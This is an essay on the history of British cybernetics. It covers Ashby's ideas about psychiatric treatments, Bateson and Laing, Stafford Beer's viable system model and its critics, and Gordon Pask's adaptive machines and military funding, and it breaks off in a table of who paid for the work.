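Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists six papers on convulsive therapy or leucotomy that Ashby published between 1949 and 1954, some with a colleague named Bassett. In 1949 he wrote about the effects of convulsive therapy on the hormones that patients excrete and of leucotomy on creative ability. Later papers covered a patient with periodic catatonia (1952), how electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) works (1953), and the effects of both treatments on the skin's electrical response to emotion (1950 and 1954). The 1954 paper, *The Effect of Electro-Convulsive Therapy on the Psycho-Galvanic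 Response*, calls ECT "one of our most useful treatments" and adds that doctors could make it more successful if they knew how it worked.

### A shock as a disturbance

The homeostat suggests one way a seizure might help. Suppose a patient has settled into behaviour that is stable but miserable. Small pushes change nothing, because the brain corrects them, as the homeostat's fast loop does. ECT would be a push strong enough to start the slow loop, the search for new settings. Pickering (2010), in *Sketches of Another Future*, says Ashby expected the doctor to stand firm and force the patient through one rearrangement after another until the patient reached something like a normal state.

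But the homeostat stops at the first stable setting it finds, healthy or not. Suppose one stable setting in five is healthy, and each shock draws a new one at random. If a doctor repeats the shock until the patient seems well, it will take five shocks on average. Giving every patient six shocks would leave only one in five well, the same as giving one, because each shock erases the result of the last. So in this model patients improve because the doctor chooses when to stop, and the doctor also decides what counts as well. Real patients tend to improve gradually over a course of ECT, which suggests that it does something other than reshuffle the brain at random.

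Ashby's work on habituation led to a similar idea. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, as when people stop noticing a clock's ticking. Ashby thought the stimulus disturbs parts of a network until they reach states it no longer affects. A strong disturbance of a different kind can knock them out of those states, and the response returns. ECT might similarly free a brain from a state it has settled into. Ashby discussed the return of lost responses at length in a 1958 conference paper but did not mention ECT there.

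Walter tried similar ideas on his robot tortoises. Pickering (2008), in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*, reports that Walter drove them "mad" by training them to make contradictory responses, then "cured" them by methods he compared to shock, sleep therapy and lobotomy. If a robot has learned both to approach and to back away when it hears a whistle, disconnecting one of the circuits responsible ends the conflict, but the robot loses what it had learned through that circuit. The homeostat suggests a similar trade-off in leucotomy. With fewer connections, the parts disturb each other less and settle sooner, but Ashby's example of the learner driver shows that they also need connections to coordinate.

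*The Application of Cybernetics to Psychiatry* (Ashby, 1954) gives two further explanations of mental illness, neither of which involves a stuck search. The cortex might work normally while a regulator elsewhere in the brain fails, so that the details of a patient's behaviour make sense but its general character is a caricature. Or heredity might set the wrong limits on an essential variable, as in people who injure themselves because they feel no pain. Both explanations put the fault inside the patient, so neither requires anyone else to change.

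In November 1958 Ashby sketched a "Blitz therapy" in his notebook, consisting of "LSD, then hypnosis while under it, & ECT while under the hypnosis". Pickering, who quotes the note, presents this as something Ashby imagined, not a treatment he gave. It is still awkward for the adaptation reading, because Ashby proposed it 18 years after he published his first theory of how a machine could adapt.

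### What the treatments achieved

A robot's recovery could not show whether these treatments helped people. *A Controlled Comparison of Simulated and Real ECT* (Lambourn and Gill, 1978) compared two groups of 16 patients with depressive psychosis. Both groups received the anaesthetic and the muscle relaxant, but only one received the six shocks, which were given to one side of the head. An assessor who did not know which patients had received shocks found a difference on only one item of a depression scale, and that difference could have been due to chance.

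That trial was small, and later evidence is more favourable. In 2003 the UK ECT Review Group pooled six trials with 256 patients and found that real ECT reduced depression considerably more than simulated ECT in the short term. It also found that shocks to both sides of the head worked better than shocks to one side, which may help explain the 1978 result. None of this supports Ashby's explanation in particular. *Mode of action of electroconvulsive therapy*, a much later review, criticises psychiatrists for finding it acceptable to say they do not know how ECT works.

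The evidence for leucotomy was worse. *Results of Leucotomy* (1951) reviewed, in the *British Medical Journal*, a book by M. Partridge, who had followed 300 patients for 18 months to three years. The reviewer complained that the figures were hard to find and that it was often unclear whether the categories overlapped. Even a clearer survey of this kind could not have shown how the patients would have fared without the operation. From the mid-1950s, psychiatrists relied increasingly on drugs instead.

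Ashby admitted in 1954 that cybernetics had not yet produced "any established triumph" in psychiatry, but he expected "a rich harvest". His last three empirical papers on psychiatry, published between 1959 and 1961, reported drug trials, including one on elderly patients with anxiety and restlessness. He gave no cybernetic explanation of how the drugs worked.

Doctors have long been uncertain about ECT. When they give it, they act on a brain they cannot fully describe, watch what happens and decide whether to act again, which is how Pickering says people should deal with an exceedingly complex system. Ignorance about the brain can be a reason for caution, but in the 1940s it was also a reason to try treatments on patients and see what worked.

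### Bateson's double bind

Bateson, the anthropologist from the Macy conferences, looked for the causes of mental illness in relationships between people. In 1956 he and three colleagues published *Toward a Theory of Schizophrenia*, which introduced the "double bind". Someone in a double bind repeatedly faces two contradictory demands, often because a gesture or tone of voice conflicts with the words. The person expects punishment for disobeying either demand, and can neither leave nor point out the contradiction.

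Their best-known example is a young man in hospital who was recovering from schizophrenia when his mother visited. He put his arm around her shoulders, and she stiffened. When he took his arm away, she asked whether he no longer loved her. He blushed, and she told him not to be so easily embarrassed by his feelings. He could not show affection or hold it back without doing something wrong. After she left, he attacked a hospital attendant.

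Pickering writes that Bateson thought of the double bind as two homeostats that have found a bad equilibrium and are stuck in a damaging oscillation. Bateson also compared it to a Zen master's paradoxical instructions to a pupil. He suggested that psychosis might be an "inner voyage" through which a person untangles contradictory demands and returns better adapted. Ashby's shock and Bateson's voyage are both ways out of a bad equilibrium through disorder. In ECT the doctor starts the process with an electric current, but in Bateson's account it has already started and other people should help it finish.

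The double bind has not held up well as an explanation of schizophrenia. In 1966 the psychologists Ringuette and Kennedy asked several groups of judges to look for double binds in parents' letters to hospital patients. Even judges who had helped develop the theory hardly agreed with each other, and they could not tell letters to patients with schizophrenia from letters to other patients. Twin and adoption studies also point to a large inherited contribution. Families can make contradictory demands, but the theory encouraged doctors to blame parents, especially mothers, on weak evidence.

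### Kingsley Hall

In the second half of the 1960s, the Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing and his colleagues in the Philadelphia Association put Bateson's ideas into practice at Kingsley Hall, a large house in London. Psychiatrists, people with severe mental illness, artists and dancers lived there together, and in principle nobody was in charge. The psychiatrists did not prescribe drugs or ECT and had no set method of helping, so they responded to each resident as best they could. The therapist Joe Berke, for example, played animal games of fighting and biting with a resident named Mary Barnes.

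The staff at Kingsley Hall expected to change too. Laing called it a place where the mad could teach the sane to go mad. A doctor who started to behave like the patient would have failed in Ashby's kind of therapy, but at Kingsley Hall this might have been a sign that the doctor was learning something.

Pickering calls Barnes the great success story of Kingsley Hall but gives no figures for the other residents. One recovery cannot show that the method works, because some people recover from psychosis under any treatment, or none. Kingsley Hall closed in 1970. Similar communities followed in Archway, north London, but the movement gradually faded. By 2010, Pickering found that the people running the Philadelphia Association seemed largely to regret its past.

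A related project provides better evidence. The American psychiatrist Loren Mosher, who had spent time at Kingsley Hall, opened a house called Soteria in California in 1971, where staff lived alongside people in the early stages of schizophrenia and used little medication. In a 2008 review, Calton and colleagues found three controlled trials of this approach, with 223 participants. The results were at least as good as those of ordinary care, with much less medication. Three small trials are not conclusive, and they did not test Laing's hope that the staff would be transformed, but they make it harder to dismiss the whole idea as a 1960s fashion.

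### Who has to change

Pickering distinguishes two ways of connecting homeostats. In a symmetric arrangement every unit can change its settings, while in an asymmetric one the operator fixes the settings of one unit and the others have to adapt to it. Pickering says Ashby thought of therapy and war as asymmetric but of social planning as symmetric, with planners and the people they plan for adapting to each other. Pickering accepts that the asymmetric version could justify doctors' existing power over patients, and he takes the symmetric version, which he finds in Bateson and Laing, as his model for the future.

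The theory does not determine whether the patient's response or the doctor's should change. Suppose that whenever the patient's agitation rises by 1 unit, the doctor's rises by 2, and whenever the doctor's rises by 1, the patient's rises by 1.5. After one trip around the loop, the original disturbance has tripled, because 2 × 1.5 = 3. The disturbance will die away only if this product is below 1. Reducing the patient's response from 1.5 to 0.4 lowers the product to 0.8, and reducing the doctor's from 2 to 0.5 lowers it to 0.75, so either change makes the pair stable.

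It also doesn't always favour letting both sides change. If the doctor's response stays at 2, the patient's has to fall below 0.5, which may be very hard. If the doctor is calm and stays at 0.5, the patient's only has to be below 2. So a fixed doctor can help or hinder, depending on where he is fixed. Stability also isn't the same as health, since the young man and his mother had a stable way of making each other miserable.

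Ashby and Bateson also applied the idea of feedback to different systems. Ashby's was mainly the patient's brain, so he looked for treatments that act on the brain. Bateson's was the family, and he and Laing had little to say about how the brain works. Both kinds of treatment drew on the more general idea that a system can get stuck and may need a period of disorder to escape. It is therefore a little too simple to say that one model of the brain supported both. To turn the shared idea into a treatment, someone has to decide which system is stuck and who should do the changing.

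The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced leucotomy in 1935 and ECT followed in 1938, before Ashby published anything on adaptive machines. So cybernetics did not produce these treatments, and Barnwood House would have used them without it. Ashby gave doctors a new account of what they were already doing, and Blitz therapy shows that he could also use it to imagine doing more. This is evidence against the idea that people who see the world as adaptive, unknowable systems will treat each other gently. But it only weakly supports the domination reading, because the same view helped Laing's group to give up ECT.

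Pickering acknowledges that both Ashby and Walter regarded mental illness as a defect to remove, and the title of his book's chapter on Walter begins "From Electroshock". But at the end of the 2010 talk, he says that none of the projects he has discussed are examples of enframing. This can be true only if he leaves out Blitz therapy, which he described earlier in the talk as forcing patients to adapt to their doctors. He can leave it out because it is asymmetric, but then he is objecting to the unequal power of doctors and patients, not to a mistaken picture of the world.

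He also defends Kingsley Hall more modestly, arguing that it is good to have more ways of doing psychiatry. This is a reasonable argument for running such a house, though better evidence about what happened to the residents would strengthen it. It applies less to patients whom a hospital can hold and treat against their will, because they cannot choose among the alternatives.

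## Stafford Beer's factories and the viable system model

In the 1950s, engineers talked of an automatic factory, in which computers would control every operation. Beer, who became head of cybernetics at United Steel, compared it to a "spinal dog", a dog with its spinal cord cut off from its brain. The animal still has reflexes but cannot learn. Similarly, an automatic steel mill might keep smoothly rolling bars that nobody wanted to buy. Beer thought the factory needed a homeostat as its brain.

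His plan had three parts. The T-machine would collect figures such as tons bought, the cost of raw material and cash at the bank, and turn them into a few meaningful measures. The V-machine would issue instructions for buying, production and selling. The U-machine would sit between them and change its own settings until it found a balance between conditions inside and outside the firm.

By 1960 Beer was testing the plan at Templeborough Rolling Mills, a subsidiary of United Steel. According to Pickering, the staff reduced the mill's data each day to 12 variables, six for the state of the mill and six for its economic environment, and kept the figures as a record of past conditions. Clerks did the work of the T-machine by following written procedures, though Beer believed he could see how to automate it. He could not yet build a U-machine, so the mill's managers made the decisions instead,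 and the trial tested only a way of informing them.

### Ponds and water fleas

A U-machine would need enough variety to cope with a steel market, but Ashby had calculated that a large homeostat with every part connected would practically never settle. Beer hoped to find a system in nature that had already settled. He did not want to design one, because an engineer who has to "design the damn thing" must first understand what it will face. He considered the economy exceedingly complex, and he thought only a self-organising controller could control such a system.

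Beer considered rats, pigeons, bees, ants and termites, and tried several smaller creatures. *Spontaneity and Control* (Hancock, 2024) describes his experiment with *Daphnia*, water fleas a few millimetres long. Beer put a colony in a tank and fed it dead leaves laced with iron filings. Once the animals had swallowed the iron, he could influence them with a magnetic field, which would represent information from the factory. He planned to read the colony's response from electrical changes in the tank. But the animals excreted the filings, the water filled with tiny magnets, and whatever organisation the colony had been developing collapsed.

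Beer also tried to use light to communicate with *Euglena*, a single-celled organism. Finally he set up a whole pond community in a tank, including a leech, and wrote in 1962 that he tinkered with it "in the middle of the night". According to Pickering, the research failed for practical reasons, not on principle, because Beer never found a useful way to connect a sufficiently rich living system to a factory.

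Even with better connections, the pond might have settled into a stable state while the mill lost money, because a pond adapts in ways that keep its inhabitants alive. Beer would have had to arrange the signals so that the pond could be stable only when the mill was doing well, and someone would have had to define "well". When he presented the plan at a symposium on self-organisation in Illinois in 1960, a doctor in the audience objected that the brain seemed to have no religion and asked whether it wanted to be evil or good. Beer believed that people could train such controllers to pursue chosen ends, even socialism, but those ends would then come from the trainer.

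IBM, RCA and the National Cash Register Company were among the companies that asked the organisers for the text of the proposal.

### Five functions

Beer gave up on removing people from the factory, and in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) he placed human managers where he had once hoped to put ponds. He worried mainly about the rate of change. A company that takes three years to adjust to a new technology will never catch up if another arrives every two years. He looked for an organisation that adapts quickly, and took the human nervous system as his example.

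Beer's viable system model describes five linked functions that an organisation needs in order to survive change, which he called Systems One to Five. One person may perform several of these functions, and the members of a committee may share one.

| Function | Task | In the bakery company |
|---|---|---|
| System One | Does the organisation's work and manages it from day to day | Three bakeries, each with its own manager |
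| System Two | Stops the units from disrupting one another | A shared timetable for the delivery lorries |
| System Three | Runs the whole in the present, shares out resources and checks results | The operations director |
| System Four | Watches the outside world and plans ahead | A team that follows wheat prices, rivals and customers' tastes |
| System Five | Decides what the organisation is for and settles conflicts between Three and Four | The board |

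System Two deals with the kind of overcorrection that made Wiener's first predictor useless. Without a timetable, one bakery that ran short of lorries on Monday might book extra ones on Tuesday. The other two bakeries would then run short and overbook on Wednesday. All three managers would be acting sensibly, but the shortages would get worse.

System Three also needs a way to check what the bakeries report. The director might audit the accounts or visit a bakery unannounced. The managers in Systems Three and Four often disagree, for example when one group wants new ovens and the other wants to open cafés. Beer wanted each group to adjust to the other, with the board stepping in only if they could not reach a balance.

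The Cwarel Isaf Institute's *Viable System Model* (2002), a copy of a paper Beer wrote in 1984, explains how this goes wrong. People in System Five have usually come up through System Three and feel uncomfortable with no duties "beyond being wise and pleasant". When something breaks, they take over the problem they understand and never return to their own role. In our example, a former operations director who now chairs the board spends the week mending an oven instead of dealing with the supermarket opening across the road.

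Each bakery also contains all five functions. Its ovens and shifts do the work, a rota keeps them from clashing, and the bakery manager runs current operations and, ideally, plans for the future. The company itself belongs to a local economy. Beer called this nesting recursion and compared it to a set of Russian dolls. It lets each level deal with most of its own problems. He admitted that the boundaries of a viable system are arbitrary, and that he might not have ended up with five functions if he had divided them differently.

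### Where the variety goes

Each bakery makes 30 products, and on any day each product may run out, sell roughly as planned or leave waste. One bakery's day can therefore turn out in 3³⁰ ways, or about 200 trillion. For all three bakeries, the variety is about 143 bits. No director could keep up with that, so each bakery's manager deals with the individual products and reports only whether total waste was low, normal or high. The director now faces 27 possible combinations of reports, a variety of 4.8 bits.

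This reduces variety on the way up. The bakeries also reduce their customers' variety by offering 30 products instead of baking whatever anyone asks for. Both reductions have drawbacks. For example, if a bakery throws away rolls but runs out of rye bread, its total may look normal. Beer expected System Three to discard almost all the information that reached it, so an organisation built on his model depends heavily on choosing the right few measures.

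The director has to amplify variety on the way down. She could order every bakery to cut its flour by 10%, but Beer used such cuts as an example of a policy that no channel of communication can enrich. The rye bread would run out even earlier. Or she could set a limit on waste and let each manager decide whether to bake less, the same or more of each product. Each bakery then has 200 trillion possible responses to one short instruction. Beer's own example of such a message was a map reference, which is a few digits long but gives someone with the map a great deal of information.

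The filters would be dangerous if they blocked urgent information, so Beer added an alarm channel, which he called "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. If a bakery's waste stays high for two days, for example, the manager gets an alert and has two more days to fix the problem before it goes to the director, and then to the board. On most days the board receives no alerts. An alert indicates only that something is wrong and that the people closest to it have not fixed it.

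Beer thought a nation could have such a channel too. In Chile, the only place he had the chance to build the model from scratch, he imagined giving citizens dials to register their pleasure or displeasure. When a politician spoke on television, a large meter beside them would show the total, and everyone would know that the politician could see it too. But a dial has very little variety, so the politician would learn that people disliked the speech without learning what they wanted instead.

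### How much freedom, and for what

Beer's rule about autonomy is the best argument for seeing the model as a design for freedom. The parts of a viable system should have as much autonomy as possible "short of threatening the integrity of the whole" (quoted in Corfield, *Stafford Beer*, 2023). Higher levels may intervene only as far as they must to hold the organisation together. Beer wanted the divisions of a firm to work like the heart and lungs, which mostly run without conscious direction. Swann, in *Towards an anarchist cybernetics*, argues that radical groups trying to limit central control can learn from Beer, although scholars critical of management have tended to dismiss cybernetics.

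How much freedom the rule gives a bakery depends on the purpose someone has chosen for the company, because that purpose determines what counts as a threat to the whole. Suppose one of the three bakeries wants to switch to expensive organic bread. The director has grounds to stop it if the company exists to sell cheap bread, but she has grounds to allow it if the company exists to provide secure jobs and the switch would keep the bakery open.

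Beer called freedom "a computable function of systemic purpose as perceived" and acknowledged that this sounded heartless (quoted in Thomas, 2006, *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*). His position enraged his critics. John Adams, responding in 1973 to a lecture by Beer, called the model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny" and said it worked as well for a slave and his master as for a worker and a minister. In 1977 Patrick Rivett asked who controls the controller. Peter Checkland, reviewing one of Beer's later books, was alarmed that units Beer wanted to call autonomous would have only the freedom that the system's cohesion allowed.

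Adams exaggerated, since a tyrant has no reason to accept Beer's limit on intervention. Werner Ulrich made a more exact criticism in 1981. He distinguished a system's ability to keep itself stable from its ability to choose its own purposes, and argued that Beer's model provided only for the first. Workers in such a system might become more effective, but only as tools of production. In the case of the bakeries, Ulrich's criticism seems right about the five functions themselves. The functions show where the decision about purpose belongs but not who should make it, so a board of shareholders could fill System Five as easily as an assembly of bakers.

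Beer replied that shareholders, employees, customers and environmentalists would indeed all answer the question "What business are we in?" differently, but that the model had not created this difficulty and at least made it explicit. He also liked to recall that he had assumed President Allende was System Five, until Allende told him it was the people. This is a good democratic answer, but it came from Allende, not from the model.

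Beer also replied that an employee, unlike a liver, can resign if he finds the system oppressive, and that the firm will usually replace him. That may satisfy a worker with other offers, but it is little help to someone in a town with one employer. It is even less help to the citizen of a state, and Beer applied the model to states as well.

Thomas defends Beer by arguing that the critics used the word "freedom" carelessly. He says freedom depends on several logically independent things, since people care about what shaped their choices as well as about being free from interference. He finds that Beer's writings take account of these differences and that the critics ignore them. That is a fair complaint against Adams's slogans, but it doesn't answer Ulrich's point, because a writer can care about every kind of freedom and still design an organisation that an owner could use to restrict it.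 Pickering also accepts that someone could turn the model into a chain of command by replacing mutual adjustment with one-way orders.

Beer later devised a procedure, "syntegration", that deals with purpose more directly. It assigns 30 people to the edges of an icosahedron, a solid with 30 edges and 12 corners, and a topic to each corner. Each person joins the discussions at the two ends of their edge, so each topic has five people. Ideas pass from one group to the next, and nobody has a central position. The participants can also redefine the topics. Beer called this "perfect democracy", and it does let a group work out its purpose. However, somebody still has to choose the 30 people, and a board could ignore their conclusions.

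### Beer and Hayek

The audience for Beer's talk in Illinois included Friedrich Hayek, who had argued since the 1930s that central planning could not work. His reason was that economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A baker knows that Saturday's school fair will need 200 extra rolls, but no planning office could collect every such fact in time to use it. In a market, the baker orders more flour, and prices pass on the effect to people who have never heard of the fair.

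Hayek found Beer's approach to controlling companies "a revelation", according to Beer's diary. Mirowski thinks the two men had a great deal in common, and he accused Pickering of refusing to discuss it. Goodwin confirms that Hayek is missing from the index of Pickering's 2010 book. Hancock has since compared Beer and Hayek in detail. He argues that they shared a philosophy of knowledge and control, in which no one can know an economy completely and order can arise in it without a central designer.

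Neither Beer nor Hayek wanted to leave that order entirely to itself. In 1964 Hayek compared society to iron filings scattered over a magnet. We can predict the general shape they will form but not where each filing will lie, so he thought a government should set general rules and leave the details alone. Hancock thinks Beer's talk may have suggested the image, but this is a guess, and the diary is Beer's own account of a compliment. Hayek's interest in cybernetics did not depend on that one evening, however. *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015) shows that Hayek borrowed the idea of negative feedback to explain how purposeful behaviour arises. A doctoral student at the Illinois laboratory also wrote that his own adaptive machine worked much like the brain as Hayek had described it.

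In the bakery example, Hayek would let prices coordinate independent bakeries, and if one failed, its customers would go elsewhere. Beer would keep the bakeries in one organisation and design the channels between them. Its System Five would choose a common purpose, which Hayek did not think a market had or needed. Hancock says that Beer favoured economic centralisation as a condition of political freedom, while Hayek favoured political centralisation to protect economic freedom from organised labour. In the early 1980s Hayek told a Chilean newspaper, "Personally, I prefer a liberal dictator to democratic government lacking liberalism."

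Both men accepted that knowledge is limited, but Hayek concluded that democracy should not interfere with the market, while Beer concluded that planners needed better ways to listen. According to Hancock, one programme prevailed over the other in Chile because of soldiers and politicians, not because its theory was better.

### Beer's revival

Crooked Timber's *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer* (2023) attributes the recent interest in Beer to histories of his work in Chile and to the fiftieth anniversary of the coup there. The economist Dan Davies brought him to a wider audience in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which is mostly about why institutions produce results that nobody in them claims to want. Davies adopts Beer's suggestion that an organisation is a kind of artificial intelligence, able to make decisions that none of its members would have made. In an interview with the New Books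 Network, he said that such a system is not conscious and has no incentives, only consistent ways of responding.

Dan Davies's best-known idea is the "accountability sink". Chicago Reference's summary of *The Unaccountability Machine* defines it as a system that hands decisions over to a rule book or standard procedure, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. When an airline removes a passenger from an overbooked flight, for example, the person at the gate can only apologise and repeat the policy. In Beer's terms, the rule book reduces the passenger's variety to a few permitted cases, and no alarm channel carries the passenger's anger to the people who wrote the rules.

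The economist J. Bradford DeLong (2024) reads Davies's book as proposing a revival of management cybernetics, which would keep information flowing between decision-makers and the people who live with their decisions. Cairncross, in *Time to Pull the Plug?*, found the book "somewhat disjointed". The Good Men Project's reviewer was more sympathetic, but had wondered since the 1990s why the viable system model had made so little difference to organisations. Davies could be right about accountability sinks even if Beer's five functions are not the best way to deal with them.

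### Whether it works

Beer claimed that four decades of consulting had shown his model to produce efficiency gains of 30 to 60%, according to Walker (2020) in *The VSM Guide*. Walker wanted to check this with a small business that had used the model, but could not find one because most users were very large companies outside Britain. Other consultants have also reported good results. *Five experiences with the viable system model* draws on more than 100 consulting and training projects run from St Gallen in Switzerland. But consultants choose which results to report, and the companies that hire them might have improved anyway.

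Schwaninger and Scheef, who also have St Gallen connections, ran the broadest test. For *A Test of the Viable System Model* (2016), they surveyed people at a business congress in Austria, most of them senior managers, and got 261 usable questionnaires. They asked how well developed each of the five functions was. Since they could not observe whether the firms would survive, they used each firm's culture as a substitute, asking respondents to place it between opposites such as "open" and "closed" or "modest" and "arrogant".

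Firms with stronger Systems One, Two, Four and Five had healthier cultures by this measure. Together with the firm's age and size, the five scores accounted for about half of the variation. System Three had a slight negative effect, which was larger in small firms. Schwaninger and Scheef suggested that companies now do System Three's work through teams and networks that their survey didn't cover, and concluded that the results strongly supported the model. But Beer claimed that all five functions are necessary, so a negative result for one of them is evidence against his claim unless the survey measured that function badly.

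A more basic weakness of the survey, which Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledge, is that the same person rated both the functions and the culture, and a manager who is happy at work may rate everything highly. Financial results are less open to this bias, but the survey's financial results were inconclusive. In 212 of the organisations, no function scored above 3 on a five-point scale, yet the average age of the firms was 53 years. Either weak versions of the functions are enough for survival or many firms manage without them.

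Two earlier dissertations came closer to measuring survival. Crisan Tran studied start-ups in 2006 and found that a strong System Four helped, although her other results were less clear. In 2005 Frost found that informal groups of specialists at Siemens lasted longer when they had more of Beer's functions. Frost's result is encouraging, but an informal group inside a large company can dissolve without any business failing.

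Beer also made his theory hard to refute. He held that an organisation can exist without being properly viable, and gave universities and hospitals as examples of institutions "creaking and choking" along. If a firm without the five functions fails, that confirms the theory, and if it survives, a defender can say it may still fail later. A fairer test would be to score several hundred young firms on the five functions, wait ten years and count how many were still in business.

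## Gordon Pask's machines and who paid for British cybernetics

In the 1950s Beer regularly travelled to London to work through the night with Gordon Pask who, like him, struggled to persuade businesses that cybernetics was useful. Pask had read Wiener's *Cybernetics* as a student at Cambridge, where he also began building machines with a physicist, Robin McKinnon-Wood. According to *About Gordon Pask* (Glanville and Scott, 2001), the two men founded System Research Ltd in 1953 with Elizabeth Pask and Sheila McKinnon-Wood. The company's work included a light show, a keyboard trainer and research for the US Air Force.

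### Musicolour

Pask built the first Musicolour in 1953 to find out whether a machine could learn to link sounds with visual patterns and so improve a performance. According to Bird and Di Paolo's *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, a microphone picked up the music and sent it through as many as eight filters. Each filter responded to one feature, such as a band of pitch, the rhythm or how sharply the notes began. If a filter's output rose above a threshold, a light came on.

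The threshold followed the filter's average recent input. Suppose, to simplify, that it equals the average loudness over the last four beats, including the present one. After a silence, a musician holds a low note at a loudness of 8. The threshold rises to 2, 4, 6 and then 8, so the light comes on for three beats and goes out on the fourth, when the note no longer exceeds the threshold. The musician can bring the light back by playing at 12, which raises the average only to 9, or by resting for four beats, after which even a note at 2 will be loud enough.

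This only partly explains how Musicolour "got bored". A phrase that alternated between 8 and 0 would keep the simplified light flashing forever, because 8 is always above the average of 4. Musicolour also changed the settings of its filters. Each filter had eight settings, which determined both what it responded to and which pattern the light projected. The machine favoured settings that it had not used for a while and that made one filter's output differ from the others'. With eight filters, there were 8⁸, or about 17 million, combinations. If a musician kept repeating a phrase, the same notes would stop producing the same lights.

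Musicians could still train the machine. They learned how it selected its settings and could strengthen a link they liked, such as one between high notes and a particular pattern. Pask found that once a player and the machine had settled into a stable pattern, moderate disturbances did not disrupt it. He called some of his own studies of performers "rough and ready", so the evidence is mostly his experience of watching them.

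Musicolour toured the north of England with two vans and a crew of five. In 1955 it appeared with puppets at the Boltons Theatre in London, where the show closed after a week of technical problems. The project fell into debt, and Pask considered adapting the machine for jukeboxes. A regular booking at Churchill's Club in London saved it from bankruptcy. Dancers at the nightclub responded to the lights as well as the music. Musicolour then moved to a ballroom in Streatham that held several thousand people. Pask found that in places large enough to make money, it became "another fancy lighting effect", and he shelved it in 1957.

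### A machine that taught typing

Pask, his wife and McKinnon-Wood had applied for a patent in 1956 on a different machine, SAKI (the self-adaptive keyboard instructor), which trained people to use a Hollerith key punch. The punch recorded data as holes in cards, and operators worked its 12 keys with one hand. Employers needed a great many key-punch operators, most of whom were women (Hack Education, 2015).

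SAKI had four exercise lines of 24 characters each. At first it presented the characters slowly, and a bright light showed the learner which key to press. For each character, a capacitor stored more charge the faster the learner answered correctly. SAKI then repeated the line on which the learner had been slowest. It allowed less time for the characters the learner found easy and dimmed their lights, until only the character itself appeared. If the learner began to make mistakes, the lights and the extra time came back.

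In an early prototype, Pask changed the difficulty of a whole line at once, and learners found it alternately too hard and too easy. A learner with 2 seconds for each character might take 0.8 seconds to find the 7 but 1.8 to find the 3. If the machine cuts the time to 1.4 seconds for both, she will miss every 3. If it then goes back to 2 seconds, the 7 will be too easy again. The later version could allow 1 second for the 7 and leave the 3 at 2 seconds.

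According to Pask, SAKI could turn a beginner into an expert in four to six weeks with two 35-minute sessions each working day, or roughly 23 to 35 hours of practice. He conservatively estimated that it cut training time by 30 to 50%. Beer tried the machine and reported punching eight keys a second within 45 minutes. This would be 28,800 keys an hour, about three times the top rate Pask gave for an expert, so Beer was probably doing short runs of single keys. Cybernetic Developments bought the rights in 1961 and sold or leased fifty machines, some to firms that preferred to display SAKI as a status symbol.

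The stored charges also complicate Pickering's contrast between machines that act and machines that work from a description. Bird and Di Paolo call the charges a model of the learner. The model was crude and changed with her performance, but SAKI could not have treated the 7 and the 3 differently without it.

### An ear in a dish

Pask and Beer both wanted a machine that could change in ways its designer had not specified. Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of iron grew along the paths where the most current flowed, and threads that carried little current dissolved. If Pask cut a thread, it grew back.

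One night in 1956 or 1957, they tried to make the threads respond to sound. They set up the dish to receive more current, and so grow more, whenever its electrical response to sound increased. Then they hung a microphone out of an upstairs window to pick up the dawn traffic on Baker Street. Beer later recalled that Pask watched the dish and said solemnly, "It's growing an ear." Pask reported that in later experiments a network could distinguish a tone of 50 cycles a second from one of 100.

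This was a more radical kind of adaptation than the homeostat's, because Ashby had provided all his machine's inputs, whereas the dish developed a sensitivity that nobody had built into it. But Pask and Beer still set the dish's goal, since they chose what to reward with more current. The result should also be treated with caution, because Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication.

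### One principle and several customers

Pask described his method as joining two systems, each too changeable to measure, so that together they became stable enough to measure. In Musicolour the systems were the musician and the lights, and in SAKI they were the learner and the trainer. Pask thought that people using either machine were mainly trying to reach a stable relationship with it, whatever score they were supposed to achieve.

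SAKI had a fixed standard of speed and accuracy, which Musicolour lacked, because customers for a keyboard trainer cared about the score. The learner could change the pace of the lesson but not its purpose. Beer, who admired the machine, wrote of using it, "In short, you are being conditioned." Goodwin's worry that British cybernetics was close to behaviourism therefore applies much more to SAKI than to Musicolour, although the two machines adapted in much the same way.

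The same idea also suited the military. In *The Cybernetics of Evolutionary Processes and of Self Organising Systems*, an address to a conference in Belgium, Pask (1961) thanked the Burroughs Research Corporation, Solartron and the US Air Force's Wright Air Development Division for their sponsorship. The Air Force contract was for research on "group teaching systems". The experiment that McEwan described to anarchists in 1963, in which people in cubicles had to agree on the position of an aircraft, may have been part of this research. The date and subject fit, but the connection is only a guess.

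Pask's paper shows why both a general and an anarchist could be interested. He adopted von Foerster's measure of how organised a system is,

*R* = 1 − (variety ÷ maximum variety),

and called a system self-organising while *R* is rising. Suppose a team can route its messages in 16 ways, a variety of 4 bits. If it uses all of them equally, *R* is 0. If it settles on two of them, its variety falls to 1 bit and *R* rises to 0.75. If the team then finds 16 further routes but still uses only two, the maximum rises to 5 bits and *R* to 0.8. The measure does not distinguish a team that worked out its own routine from one that an officer drilled.

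The paper's sponsors included the US Air Force, but little else in it sounds military. Pask argued that an observer of living things often does not know in advance what to measure. His example was a child psychologist, who has to give the child a good deal of freedom and follow its attention from building blocks to toy cars. This is close to what Pickering admires in British cybernetics.

Pask worked with the theatre director Joan Littlewood on the Fun Palace, a large London shed with movable parts that was never built. Pickering told Davenport (2021), in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, that the building would sometimes have rearranged itself to suit its visitors and sometimes have pushed them to find new things to do. It was also meant to address the "leisure problem", the fear that automation would leave older people in front of the television and turn young people into delinquents.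 A government worried about public order could share that aim, even though the project came from radical theatre.

### Who paid

Mirowski's sharpest point against Pickering, as Goodwin reports it, is that even the anti-establishment Pask had funding from the US Office of Naval Research for fifteen years. Glanville and Scott, who were sympathetic to Pask, confirm that the military was an important customer. Their list of his company's sponsors begins with the US Army, Navy and Air Force and the British Ministry of Defence, though it also includes several civilian bodies. Neither account gives amounts, so it is impossible to say what share of the company's income came from the military.

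| Work | Who paid |
|---|---|
| Homeostat, 1948 | Ashby built it in his spare time, partly from surplus RAF equipment |
| Ratio Club, 1949–1958 | The members, at about five shillings a meeting plus drinks |
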